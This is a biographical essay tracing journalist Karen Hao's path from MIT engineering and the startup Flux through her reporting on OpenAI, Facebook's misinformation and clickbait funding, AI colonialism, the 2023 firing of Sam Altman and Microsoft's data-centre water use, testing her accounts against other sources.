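# Karen Hao's career from MIT engineering to Empire of AI

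## From mechanical engineering to a first newsroom job, 2011 to 2018

Karen Hao is an American journalist who reports on artificial intelligence and the companies that build it. She says she was the first journalist to profile OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and she later wrote a bestselling book about it, *Empire of AI*. She trained at the same university and worked in the same startup world as many of the people she now criticises.

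Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that would match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. OpenAI's stated goal is to build it. Hao considers the term poorly defined. She said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* (transcribed in LingQ's *We Are Being Gaslit By AI Companies*) that OpenAI describes AGI to Congress as something that will cure cancer and solve climate change, to consumers as a wonderful digital assistant, and on its website as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Her complaint is fair, though these statements don't strictly contradict each other. The first two are promises about what AGI would do for people, and only the last works as a definition.

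Hao originally wanted to work on climate change, first as an engineer and then as an environmental reporter. She later made her name with AI accountability reporting, which investigates who builds and uses AI systems, who profits from them and who suffers harm.

Most of what follows rests on Hao's own recollection, chiefly in the podcast and in *Peeling Back the PR*, an early 2022 interview with the technology newsletter Reboot. Bylines, employers' biographies and the construction trade press confirm much of the outline. They can't confirm her motives, and they complicate her account of what happened to her first employer.

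### MIT

*Meet Karen* (2025), an article in The Lawrentian, the magazine of Hao's former school in New Jersey, lists her in the class of 2011. She graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015 with a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering and a minor in energy studies.

In the Reboot interview, Hao complained that she never had to take an ethics class at MIT. The school did require courses in the humanities and social sciences, but she recalled that students treated them as a joke. She directly linked that attitude to a technology industry that undervalues the kinds of expertise it needs to build things that are good for people.

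Hao's other complaint was about career fairs. Hundreds of companies came, and the longest queues were for firms like Snapchat. She remembered no employers whose main purpose was social benefit, so a student at the fair would assume that none existed. She said she might have gone to a research institute or think tank working on technology policy if she had known about them.

Hao's point about career fairs is more persuasive than her complaint about ethics, because it explains how graduates end up where they do. Tired students choose from the employers they see there, which are the ones with money. The ethics complaint depends on the claim that a compulsory course would have changed what graduates went on to build, which Hao asserts without arguing for it. It also fits a little awkwardly with her account of her first job, where she says people had excellent intentions and the trouble was money.

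### Flux

That job was at Flux, a San Francisco company that made software for designing buildings. It was the first startup to spin out of Google X, Google's laboratory for long-shot projects. Hao thought it was a perfect match between technology and the problem she cared about.

Wellesley Magazine's *Jen Carlile ’03*, a profile of one of the founders, traces the idea to 2010, when Google X gave a group of four people the problem of urban population growth. Carlile worked out that housing three billion more people by 2050 would take about 1,000 new buildings a day, each for 200 to 300 residents. The group spent 20 months studying the construction industry and followed one building project closely. They found that each trade used its own software and often worked from outdated data.

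*Google's BIM-buster app may live up to its hype* (BuiltWorlds, 2014) reported the Google X team's estimate that automated design could cut construction costs by 30 to 50 per cent and earn Google $120 billion a year. (BIM, or building information modelling, refers to shared digital models of a building.) The climate case for Flux was just as prominent. *Flux seed congrats to the first Google X spinout building better buildings* (Jurvetson, 2014), written when Flux announced its first outside funding, quoted co-founder Michelle Kaufmann's figure that powering homes and workplaces produces 40 per cent of carbon emissions. Steve Jurvetson was promoting a company he had invested in and whose board he sat on, but this was the pitch that would have reached an engineering student with a minor in energy.

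The product Flux shipped was more modest. An architect might draw a building in one program while an engineer kept its measurements in a spreadsheet. Flux connected the two through a shared store of data, so that a change in one appeared automatically in the other. In September 2015, a few months after Hao's graduation, co-founder Nick Chim told Barnes (2015), a construction journalist, that the company's focus "right now" was getting design tools to exchange data. Sustainability, which had drawn Hao to Flux, was still a main goal, but the company had put it off until later.

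Her title was application engineer. At software companies, application engineers usually help customers fit the product to their own work, but her biographies give only the title, so her actual duties are unclear.

Hao didn't stay long. She said on the podcast that a few months after she joined, the board fired the chief executive because the company was not profitable. She told Reboot that Flux "failed spectacularly" and that Google X had scrubbed the company from its website.

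The outside record supports some of Hao's account. Flux did change leaders, with Chim as chief executive in 2014 and Jamie Roche in the post by early 2018. Coverage of the company from those years does not explain the change, so the claim of a firing relies on Hao's account. The business as a whole did not collapse in her first months there. Barnes (2015) reported in *Flux Flexes Fundraising Muscles, Flashes $29M in New Cash* that in December 2015 Flux had 30 employees, hundreds of customers and $29 million in new investment. It kept its tools running until 31 March 2018, more than a year after Hao had left. The failure she saw may have been that of the company's mission, or of her faith in it.

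Even in 2018 Roche denied that the company was folding. He told Grimm (2018), in *Talking with Jamie Roche, CEO of Flux Data Inc, About Their Changes*, that Flux would cut staff and turn to software for real estate. Leading design firms had liked the product, but contractors and the wider market had not adopted it, and keeping up with constant changes in other companies' design programs had proved very expensive. BuiltWorlds' *Flux Shifts Direction* reported that Flux had raised around $40 million and still had a considerable part of it. The company later became Helix.Re. Roche had every reason to call a retreat a change of direction, and "failed" is a reasonable word for a company that abandoned the product it had spent years building, but "spectacularly" is harder to justify when it still had money left.

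### The lesson she drew

Hao came away believing that venture capital is a poor way to fund work on long-term problems. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies, hoping a few will grow very large, and they need those returns within the life of a fund, typically about ten years. In the Reboot interview, Hao said that fighting climate change is long and laborious, while venture capitalists are impatient. On the podcast, she gave a different reason, that many of the problems most in need of solving will never make money and so will be passed over in a place organised around profitable technology.

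These are different claims, and Flux is better evidence for the first. Roche's explanation was that the building industry was not ready and that it might be "too soon" for what Flux was selling, which leaves open whether better building software could eventually make money. The investors were not especially impatient either, since Flux became a separate company in 2012 and released its first product only in December 2015, the same month it raised its largest sum. A startup can also fail because too few people want its product, which has little to do with its financing.

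One company can't settle the question either way, but the experience gave Hao a habit of asking about a firm's incentives before asking what its staff believe. In *Covering AI and ethics washing in the tech industry with Karen Hao* (2021), a profile by WiDS Worldwide, an organisation for women in data science, she describes colleagues at the startup who sincerely wanted social change but had no incentive or pathway to bring it about.

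### Learning to be a journalist

After deciding against the technology industry, Hao looked for work that depended less on profit. She considered government, nonprofits and journalism, but had no background in any of them. She had always liked writing, and she has named Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book on pesticides that helped start the modern environmental movement, as one of her reasons for choosing journalism.

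Hao first took day trips to the two journalism schools near San Francisco, at Stanford and at the University of California, Berkeley, where she sat in on classes and asked students about the work. She liked what she heard, especially the idea that a news organisation keeps its reporters separate from the people responsible for making money.

She knew no journalists, so she next searched MIT's alumni database for every graduate who had worked as one. She found about 50 over 70 years and wrote to all of them. Perhaps 15 replied, and she asked each by phone how they had moved from engineering to reporting. They had either gone to graduate school or kept writing, publishing and applying for internships until something worked. She couldn't afford graduate school, which left the second route.

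The advice came from people it had worked for. Engineers who tried writing for a year or two, got nowhere and went back to engineering would be unlikely to turn up in a search for journalists. It worked quickly for Hao. She learned to write an article in a class on edX, the online course platform that MIT and Harvard founded, and offered that one article around until it got her an unpaid internship at *Sierra*, the magazine of the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation. She doesn't say when the internship was, but it was most likely in 2016.

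From there she moved to a fellowship at *Mother Jones*, a nonprofit magazine known for investigations. The independent record is firmer here. *Articles by Karen Hao*, a contributor page at the environmental news site Grist, lists her as an online editorial fellow at *Mother Jones* in San Francisco, covering science, technology and the environment. One of her stories from the fellowship, *Environmentalists and Trump can agree on one thing* (Hao, 2017), is dated 15 March 2017 and is about policy and pressure groups, not technology. Environmental groups had cheered when President Trump pulled the United States out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade deal among Pacific countries. Some of them, including the Sierra Club, then turned to the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994, which Trump also wanted to renegotiate. NAFTA was the first international trade deal with side agreements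 on labour and the environment, but environmentalists had always had a low opinion of it.

### The technology desk

Hao wanted to keep writing stories like that. "But people don't hire environmental reporters", she told Reboot. In 2016 editors wanted technology reporters, as the "techlash", a public turn against the large technology companies, was beginning and interest in AI was growing. With an MIT engineering degree and a Google X spinout on her résumé, she was asked at every application whether she would like to be on the tech desk.

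Her remark about environmental reporters is an exaggeration, since *Sierra* and *Mother Jones* had both taken her on to do roughly that kind of reporting. But one position was unpaid and the other was a fellowship, and she got her staff job through technology reporting.

She took it "pretty begrudgingly", but then found she had advantages. She could read technical papers without fear, and her friends worked in the industry, so she knew whom to call. She also thought other reporters misunderstood the industry. Some of the kindest and smartest people she knew worked for technology companies that did not do the good they advertised, and she wanted to know why. She was writing partly for those friends, who she thought heard too little from anyone outside San Francisco.

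Her first newsroom job was at Quartz, an online business news publication, where she worked from 2017 to 2018. She seems to have started there on another fellowship. World Economic Forum's *Karen Hao*, a contributor biography from that period, describes her as a "Tech Fellow" covering technology for Quartz. The Org's *Karen Hao*, a compiled career profile and so a weaker source, lists her later title as junior data scientist. Her subsequent biographies just say data scientist.

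*Karen Hao*, a short biography by the German cultural institute Goethe-Institut, says that she worked across the editorial and product teams, writing about the future of cities, prototyping machine-learning models (software that learns patterns from examples) and helping build a chatbot for the television series *Westworld*.

The chatbot came out of Quartz's Bot Studio, a team that designed conversational programs. cmykyle's *HBO*, a portfolio page about the project, describes how the bot, TES, posed as a service for important guests of the fictional company in the series. Each week it asked users personality questions and sorted them into secret teams based on their answers. Players had to share what they knew to work out the bot's real purpose, and fans traded clues on Reddit. Quartz was trying the same format on news at the time. In March 2018, Nieman Lab's *Quartz launches a Facebook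 Messenger bot* (2018) reported Quartz's claim that 90 per cent of users had finished an earlier bot's conversation and none had unsubscribed. The article also expressed a personal dislike of most chatbots.

Hao had liked journalism because it kept reporters separate from the business, but her first staff job was partly on the business side, where she helped make a promotional game for a television network. In that job she built conversational software and machine-learning models, though only small ones, before she began reporting on them.

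Quartz's *Google is finally admitting it has a filter bubble problem*, from early 2018, is a useful sample of the desk's reporting, whoever on the staff wrote it. A search for "are reptiles good pets" brought up a highlighted answer in favour of reptiles, while "are reptiles bad pets" brought up one against. The article traces this to the ranking system, which matched the exact words of a query and so returned answers that reflected people's own assumptions. Google planned to have the system recognise the intent behind a question and show more than one answer. When Quartz asked about climate change, a spokesperson agreed that under the new design someone asking whether it is real would, in theory, see arguments on both sides.

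Later in 2018, after about two years in journalism, Hao left Quartz to cover AI full time for *MIT Technology Review*, her alma mater's magazine.

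## Reporting on AI at MIT Technology Review, 2018 to 2022

In less than four years at *MIT Technology Review*, Hao wrote a profile of OpenAI, two long investigations of Facebook and a series comparing the AI industry to colonial powers. OpenAI stopped speaking to her after the profile, and Facebook disputed both investigations.

### The AI beat

Hao started as a reporter. She was senior AI reporter by April 2021, when she was the guest on Earwolf's podcast episode *Why Facebook Refuses to Fix the Misinformation Crisis It Created* (2021), and senior AI editor by early 2022. The magazine's staff page listed 226 posts by her while she was still a senior reporter. It described her beat as the ethics and social impact of AI and its uses for social good, though nearly all of her best-known stories are about harm.

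Hao also wrote *The Algorithm*, a newsletter on AI news and research. MIT Technology Review's sign-up page, *Newsletter Preferences*, listed it for Fridays with the tagline "Artificial intelligence, demystified". The Webby Awards honour work on the internet, and their page *The Algorithm* (2019) lists it as a nominee among email newsletters, with Hao as reporter and the magazine as entrant. Some accounts of her career say instead that the awards named it one of the best newsletters.

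She later co-produced *In Machines We Trust*, a podcast featuring people who build, study and use AI. The podcast won a Front Page Award for investigative reporting. The biography published with her recorded talk *AI Colonialism* (Hao, 2023) lists two Front Page Awards and the ASME Next Award for Journalists Under 30, which the American Society of Magazine Editors gave her in 2022.

Hao told Reboot that when she began covering AI, she read five or ten papers a week and then called leading researchers. Once she knew roughly what AI could and couldn't do, she could recognise that most researchers rejected claims such as a startup's promise to solve AGI in two years. She kept asking researchers what had changed so that she had her own understanding before she spoke to companies, which had a financial interest in the answer. Her technical questions sometimes surprised company representatives,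 who then became more candid about what their systems could do.

This is a good defence against marketing, but it works less well when researchers are divided or mistaken, as they often have been about the speed of progress in AI. She also could not learn from papers how a laboratory behaved in private.

### Three days at OpenAI

On 7 August 2019 Hao began a three-day visit to OpenAI's San Francisco office. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to share its research, code and patents. *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of her eventual article, explains that OpenAI soon needed far more money to keep up with rivals such as Google's DeepMind. In early 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

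Hao and Niall Firth, her editor at the magazine, give different accounts of how the profile came about. Firth says Hao pitched it. In May 2026 Hao told Cadwalladr (2026), in *It’s not progress, and we can stop it*, that her editor had suggested it, and that she got it because OpenAI was "not so serious to give to the senior AI reporter". Both could be true if an editor mentioned the company and Hao then proposed the profile, but neither has described it that way.

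Hao expected OpenAI to be open, but it tightly controlled what she saw and whom she met. Her first meeting was with Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Early on, she asked them why anyone should spend billions of dollars on AGI when the money could do so much else for society. By her account, Brockman paused for about 12 seconds. She had thought the question was easy, and his silence led her to ask many more.

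A pause remembered nearly seven years later is weak evidence, and the question was harder than Hao acknowledges, since most people would pause if asked to compare AGI with every other good use of several billion dollars. The published case had much more support, including nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends of the company and outside experts. Many of the current and former employees insisted on anonymity.

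In February 2020 the magazine published the profile, *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020). It opened with the staff's annual vote on when AGI would arrive, in which half the laboratory thought it likely within 15 years. Hao's main finding was "a misalignment between what the company publicly espouses and how it operates". She wrote that competition and the need for money had worn away the founding ideals of transparency and collaboration, and that the company had become preoccupied with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) highlighted the almost religious standing of OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles.

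Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and then left, responded on Twitter that OpenAI "should be more open" and that his confidence in its safety was "not high", Holmes reported in *Elon Musk just criticized the artificial intelligence company he helped found*. Musk singled out Dario Amodei, then a senior figure at OpenAI and now head of its rival Anthropic. The criticism of Amodei was Musk's own. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* described Hao's treatment of Amodei as somewhat positive. Musk was also hardly neutral, having said when he left that he disagreed with OpenAI's direction and that Tesla's AI teams were competing with it.

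Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, argued over the profile online. Some thought it hostile and light on evidence. They cited Rao Kambhampati, an AI researcher who had himself criticized OpenAI in the past, who felt it had the tone of a hit piece without the hit. One critic advised people not to trust Hao in future, while another suspected that editors had sharpened the headline and tone. Her defenders replied that a company called OpenAI can't be surprised when people expect openness. They also thought OpenAI had oversold its work, for instance when it announced that it and Microsoft would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI" without adding "we hope". Others pointed out that overselling was common across the field.

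The defenders have the better case. OpenAI had won support by promising openness, so it owed people an explanation when it became less open, even if it had good reasons. But the complaint about evidence has some merit, because the for-profit arm was already public knowledge and much of what Hao added came from unnamed sources.

### Losing access

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not fight the profile in public. Hao later learned that he had emailed the staff about it. In her paraphrase to Cadwalladr, he wrote that the story was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only draw attention to it, so they should get on with good work and prove the reporter wrong.

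Hao also said that OpenAI blacklisted her from "ever" interviewing its people again. The Nation (2025) reported more exactly that the company refused to speak with her for three years.

At first she was alarmed and wondered whether she had misunderstood the job. She hadn't yet learned about access journalism, reporting that depends on a company continuing to grant interviews and information. Her mentors told her not to practice it, because if she lost one way of getting information she could always find another. She now thinks the practice is widespread and blames the weak finances of the press. Publications need scoops to attract readers and subscribers, and technology companies can supply them in return for friendly coverage.

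Hao still used official access in her reporting. She needed OpenAI's permission to spend three days in its office, and her next big investigation began with an invitation from a publicist.

### Facebook's Responsible AI team

In the spring of 2020, Ari Entin, who handled communications for Facebook's AI work, asked Hao if she wanted a closer look at it. A year earlier, Facebook had given *The New York Times* a series of interviews with its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, which led to a sympathetic profile. Hao understood the offer as a bid for similar coverage, writing that "it was apparently my turn".

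She chose to follow Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built some of Facebook's first algorithms for targeting content at users and now led its Responsible AI team. Over nine months of reporting, she called him regularly by video and interviewed executives, current and former employees, and outside experts. When she asked about lies and hate speech, Entin and Quiñonero steered her back to AI bias, in which algorithms discriminate against particular groups of users. This became the subject of her article, which the magazine published in March 2021 as *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021).

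Hao first explained how Facebook chose its algorithms. Engineers trained a model to predict which posts a person would like or share, then tried it on a small group of users. If engagement (such as likes, comments and shares) fell too far, they discarded the model. Since people react strongly to outrageous material, this process favoured models that spread it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had published a chart in 2018 showing that engagement rose as posts came closer to breaking the company's rules.

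Quiñonero's team began that April with five people and few resources. In late August, President Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero, and bias became the team's top priority, with more money and staff. The team never received a mandate to limit misinformation by changing the systems that recommended posts. Hao attributed this to Facebook's interests, since work on bias helped the company avoid regulation that might slow its growth, while work on misinformation would have reduced engagement.

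Her most telling example was a dispute over what "fairness" meant. Under the team's guidelines, a fair detector should flag more conservative posts if conservatives posted more misinformation than liberals, and vice versa. Staff under Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, wanted detectors that affected conservatives no more than liberals, regardless of who posted more misinformation. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff had blocked a medical misinformation model on those grounds after it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The magazine later corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan himself had used the team's fairness tool.

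Facebook replied that many teams shared the work on misinformation, but Hao's evidence on this point is strong. She had asked for a full list of Facebook's projects in this area and found none with a mandate to fix the recommendation systems. Schroepfer had also told her that creating a dedicated team for an important problem was "best practice".

Her account of the motive is harder to prove. A spokesperson said that Facebook built the team "because it was the right thing to do". Hao wrote that everything the company did or chose not to do came from Zuckerberg's desire for growth. That claim is too sweeping, because it explains both the projects Facebook backed and the ones it dropped, so almost nothing could count against it. Bias was also a real problem, and the US housing department had alleged that Facebook's algorithms illegally showed housing ads according to race. The narrower evidence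 is more convincing. Facebook tied pay to engagement and growth. An internal task force also proposed ways to reduce polarisation, some of which it called "antigrowth", and the company's leaders then let most of the proposals lapse.

Schroepfer and Yann LeCun, whom Facebook had hired in 2013 to lead its AI research lab, attacked the story on Twitter. LeCun blamed talk radio for hateful content. Quiñonero had told Hao something similar, that people would spread lies with or without AI. That may well be true, but it doesn't address what she found about his team's work. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell supported Hao. They had recently lost their jobs leading Google's ethical AI team after a dispute over a critical paper, so both sides had a personal stake.

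Two weeks after Hao published her investigation, Zuckerberg testified before Congress. In *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem*, Ohlheiser (2021) reported that Representative Debbie Dingell cited the investigation and asked him whether his 2018 claim about engagement still held. Hao told WiDS Worldwide that she was glad to see policymakers use her investigation. Earwolf overstated her finding when it advertised her podcast interview by saying that Facebook had told its AI teams to stop fighting misinformation. Hao had found that the Responsible AI team never had that job.

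### Following the clickbait money

Hao's other Facebook investigation relied much less on company insiders. *How Facebook and Google fund global misinformation* (Hao, 2021), published in November, argued that the two companies were paying for false content as well as spreading it.

Facebook's Instant Articles programme let publishers post stories that opened inside the Facebook app and shared the advertising revenue with them. Large Western publishers found the payments too small, but in poorer countries they could be worth ten times an average salary. Facebook did little at first to check who was joining. "Clickbait farms" copied popular stories and posted them across many pages at once. Google paid many of the same operators for ads on their websites.

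The story opened with Myanmar. In 2015, six of the ten websites with the most Facebook engagement there belonged to legitimate media. Facebook opened Instant Articles to publishers worldwide in 2016, and by 2018 none of the top ten belonged to legitimate media. The timing suggests that the program's payments caused the change, but it isn't proof on its own.

Hao told Reboot that she tries to be realistic from the start about what data she can get. She limited this story to what she knew was in CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracked engagement with public pages. She worked with Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who had written an internal report on clickbait farms in 2019. Allen wrote a program to find groups of pages that posted in close coordination and targeted people who spoke the languages of other countries. They kept only the groups that included or heavily promoted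 a page on Facebook's public lists of publishers eligible for payment. They found more than 2,000 pages run from Cambodia and Vietnam this way.

Joe Osborne, a spokesperson for Facebook's parent company Meta, called the analysis "flawed" because many of the pages had not actually made money on Facebook. Hao acknowledged in the article that her figures showed which pages could earn money, not which had. But Osborne also helped her case by saying that about half of the Cambodian pages had registered directly for payment, compared with the 35 per cent she had found.

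Osborne also accused her of confusing spammers who wanted money with political operatives. Hao answered that their tactics and effects were often the same. In the Philippines, for example, former employees of a clickbait company said they had promoted Rodrigo Duterte's presidential campaign simply because it drew clicks. Her answer is a good one about the harm, but Facebook's distinction matters for the remedy, since cutting off payments would hurt a spammer much more than a propagandist with another source of funds.

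The open data made the central count unusually easy to check, and Allen released his code so that others could improve on it. Hao also drew on interviews and on material that Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher, had collected from the operators' private groups. The magazine made one correction, changing the location of the operators who complained online about losing their payments from Cambodia to Myanmar.

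### Fairness without neutrality

Hao doesn't claim to be neutral. She told Reboot that older journalists acted as if they had no position, and that she belonged to a younger generation "throwing that out the window". She tries to make the argument in her stories plain, while being fair and respecting a range of views.

Hao says that all reporters select, which is part of her answer to the objection that a reporter who has already taken a position will choose the evidence that suits it. When she entered journalism, she was surprised by how much the choice of stories depended on what interested the writer. She also tries to separate people from the companies they work for, and wants to feel able to call the subject of a harsh story afterwards. The best example is Quiñonero, whom she portrayed as sincere. She reported his explanation that he had stayed at Facebook because he thought he could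 do more good inside it.

This answers the charge of hidden bias better than the charge of selective reporting. Readers who know Hao's position can allow for it, but they still don't have any interviews she left out. Her stories are most persuasive where she gave readers a way to check her claims, as with the clickbait data and Facebook's denials, many of which she printed beside the claims they disputed. Readers had to take more of the OpenAI profile on trust because it used so many anonymous sources.

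Hao also said in the interview that nobody had ever been upset when she turned publicity into a plain account of reality. She was presumably thinking of more routine stories, since she went on to mention her contentious dealings with Facebook, and OpenAI had already cut her off.

### AI colonialism

Her last big project for the magazine appeared in April 2022, a few weeks after she had left. The MIT Knight Science Journalism Fellowship, which she held at the time, and the Pulitzer Center helped fund it. Hao (2022) wrote in a Twitter thread that the project grew out of scholarship she had come across two years earlier.

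She called the subject AI colonialism, the claim that the AI industry repeats colonial patterns by taking labour, data and resources from poorer communities. In MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), her introduction to the series, Hao describes reading *The Costs of Connection*, a book on "data colonialism", during her honeymoon in Spain. She realised that she was walking through cities from which Spain had built its empire. AI companies don't conquer land or keep slaves, and she thought that accusing them of the same violence would diminish past suffering. But she saw in both a drive for profit that exploited people with little power to refuse.

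The series had four cases:

- In South Africa, surveillance tools built from people's faces and behaviour were reinforcing racial hierarchies, which she called a "digital apartheid".
- In Venezuela, companies recruited data workers, the low-paid people who label data so that AI models can learn from it, in the middle of an economic collapse.
- In Indonesia, drivers for ride-hailing apps organised to resist the algorithms that managed their work.
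- In New Zealand, an Indigenous couple were taking back control of their community's data to revive the Māori language. Hao, in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people*, told the story of their organisation, Te Hiku Media.

Marketplace interviewed her about the series in May 2022 for *Will the future of AI repeat past injustices*. Chatham House's *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023) credited the series with revealing exploitation, disenfranchisement and coercive surveillance "around the world". Four countries are limited evidence for such a broad claim, especially as Hao chose communities that AI had changed profoundly and devoted half of the series to people pushing back.

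Hao concluded that AI "is impoverishing" communities that have no say in its development. The Venezuelan case doesn't quite show this, because the economic crisis came first and the labelling companies took advantage of it. Someone with no other income may be exploited in such a job and still be better off with it. The New Zealand case is stronger evidence for her argument. Te Hiku was using the same kind of technology for its own community's purposes, which supports her view that much of the harm depends on who controls the data.

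## The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and training other journalists, 2022 to 2025

Hao left full-time AI reporting in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT made AI a much bigger story. *The Wall Street Journal* hired her to cover technology and society in China, and Talking Biz News, a site that follows business journalists, announced that she would move to Hong Kong in May 2022. By September 2023 she had left the newspaper and was writing a book about OpenAI.

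### Hong Kong

ChatGPT came out six months after Hao's move. She told Hendrix (2023), in the Tech Policy Press interview *The Saga at OpenAI*, that she then had to cover AI alongside China's technology industry, and that AI took up more and more of her time. By June 2023 her biography at the Haus der Kulturen der Welt, an arts centre in Berlin, gave her beat as "the intersections of AI, China, and society".

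In July 2023, in one of her last *Journal* stories, she and Deepa Seetharaman reported on Kenyan data workers who had screened harmful text for ChatGPT. The workers read and labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such text out of the chatbot's answers. They told the *Journal* that the job had traumatised them.

The defence that a bad job can be better than none had some force for the Venezuelan data workers in Hao's AI colonialism series, but it is weaker for the workers in Kenya. The material itself harmed them, and someone who needs a job can't easily judge beforehand how months of reading it will affect them.

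Book agents had been approaching Hao for some time, but she had never stayed with one idea long enough to want to spend years on it. Returning to AI, when governments had also begun to discuss it seriously, gave her the idea. She left the *Journal* to work on the book full time, and by 5 September 2023 she had also become a contributing writer covering AI for *The Atlantic* (Roush, 2023).

### The week OpenAI fired Sam Altman

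On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. For a few days it looked as if nearly all the staff might follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. On 21 November the board agreed to take him back.

*The Atlantic* published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", by Hao and staff writer Charlie Warzel, on 19 November, two days after Altman was fired and before he returned. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Hao was already researching her book, which probably helped them quickly find people willing to talk about a secretive company.

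The article traced the crisis to the release of ChatGPT a year earlier. Hao told Hendrix that OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled a for-profit arm, had attracted two kinds of employee. Some joined to build products. Others joined because they thought the nonprofit could halt commercial work if it became dangerous, and many of them feared that advanced AI could destroy humanity. ChatGPT's success convinced both groups that they had been right. The first saw a market and wanted to launch more products, while the second saw 100 million people using a tool in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways.

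OpenAI's leaders were divided in the same way. Altman and Brockman, by then the company's president, came from the startup world and wanted to keep expanding. Sutskever increasingly believed that superintelligence was near and worried that OpenAI was neglecting its mission. Hao and Warzel reported that he had led employees at a holiday party in chanting "feel the AGI". The chant is good evidence of how strongly he believed in the technology, but it doesn't explain why he would vote to remove Altman as chief executive.

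Some readers took the article as an explanation of the firing. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in a blog post also titled *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, called it "outstanding reporting" and thought it strongly supported the theory that the dismissal came from a dispute over speed and caution. But two days after Willison's post, Hao told Hendrix that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea" why the board had acted. She didn't know whether Sutskever had started the move against Altman or only delivered the message.

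Other evidence soon suggested that the board had not fired Altman over a safety dispute. Max Read wrote in the newsletter *Read Max* that Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, denied that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

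Readers could reasonably discount the summary on its own, because OpenAI's new board had commissioned that investigation and used it to endorse Altman. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired him, gave much the same reason. Fortune (2024) quoted her saying that all four directors behind the decision had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In October 2023, she had co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board.

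Hao's later reporting also gave more weight to trust. In May 2025 *The Atlantic* ran an article adapted from her book, for which she interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quoted the article's finding that Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before his removal. The board had also found that he had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board rules. Sutskever told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button for AGI". Fortune (2025) noted that the article also described the doubts that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had about Altman.

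Witnesses repeated much of this under oath in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner said there was no single cause, and cited concerns about Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026) quoted Murati describing him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Altman testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

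The first *Atlantic* article was right about the two camps, but the directors dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not directly because of the quarrel between the camps. Safety still mattered, because some of his alleged evasions concerned safety procedures, and a board that expects its company to build AGI has more reason than most to care whether its chief executive is truthful.

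Hao thought it mattered more who had taken part in the decision. She told Hendrix that a handful of people had settled the direction of AI in private while almost everyone else in the world watched. She called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, the "hidden king" of the affair. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which ran entirely on Microsoft's data centres, and Nadella had offered Altman and Brockman jobs when the board removed them.

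Hao supported the parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that called for testing and for systems that do not discriminate, but she saw its provisions on existential risk as a sign that officials had listened too much to OpenAI and similar companies. But in her own account of the crisis, the employees who most feared existential risk were the ones trying to slow OpenAI's commercial work, so the fear can't simply be a company talking point, even if companies also found it useful.

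### Microsoft's water and its oil customers

In her next major *Atlantic* story, *AI Is Taking Water From the Desert* (March 2024), Hao returned to the environment, the subject she had first wanted to cover. She went to Goodyear, Arizona, where Microsoft had bought 279 acres for data centres. According to a person familiar with the plan, part of the site was for OpenAI. Phoenix, half an hour away, had just had its hottest summer on record, and the region was in its worst drought for more than a thousand years.

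She asked the city for Microsoft's water use and received documents with every number blacked out, because Microsoft considered the figures proprietary. She then found an estimate in a report the company had filed with the city council. The estimate was that the complex would use about 56 million gallons of drinking water a year once a third building was finished, as much as 670 Goodyear families use.

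That is a modest amount for a large industrial site, as Hao acknowledged. She wrote that the servers were not about to make anyone go thirsty, and quoted the city's water director, who was not worried overall about the relationship with Microsoft. She argued that water that goes to data centres can't supply new housing. Chandler, a richer city nearby with seven data-centre complexes, had already decided that more were not worth the water and power, and had passed two ordinances to limit them.

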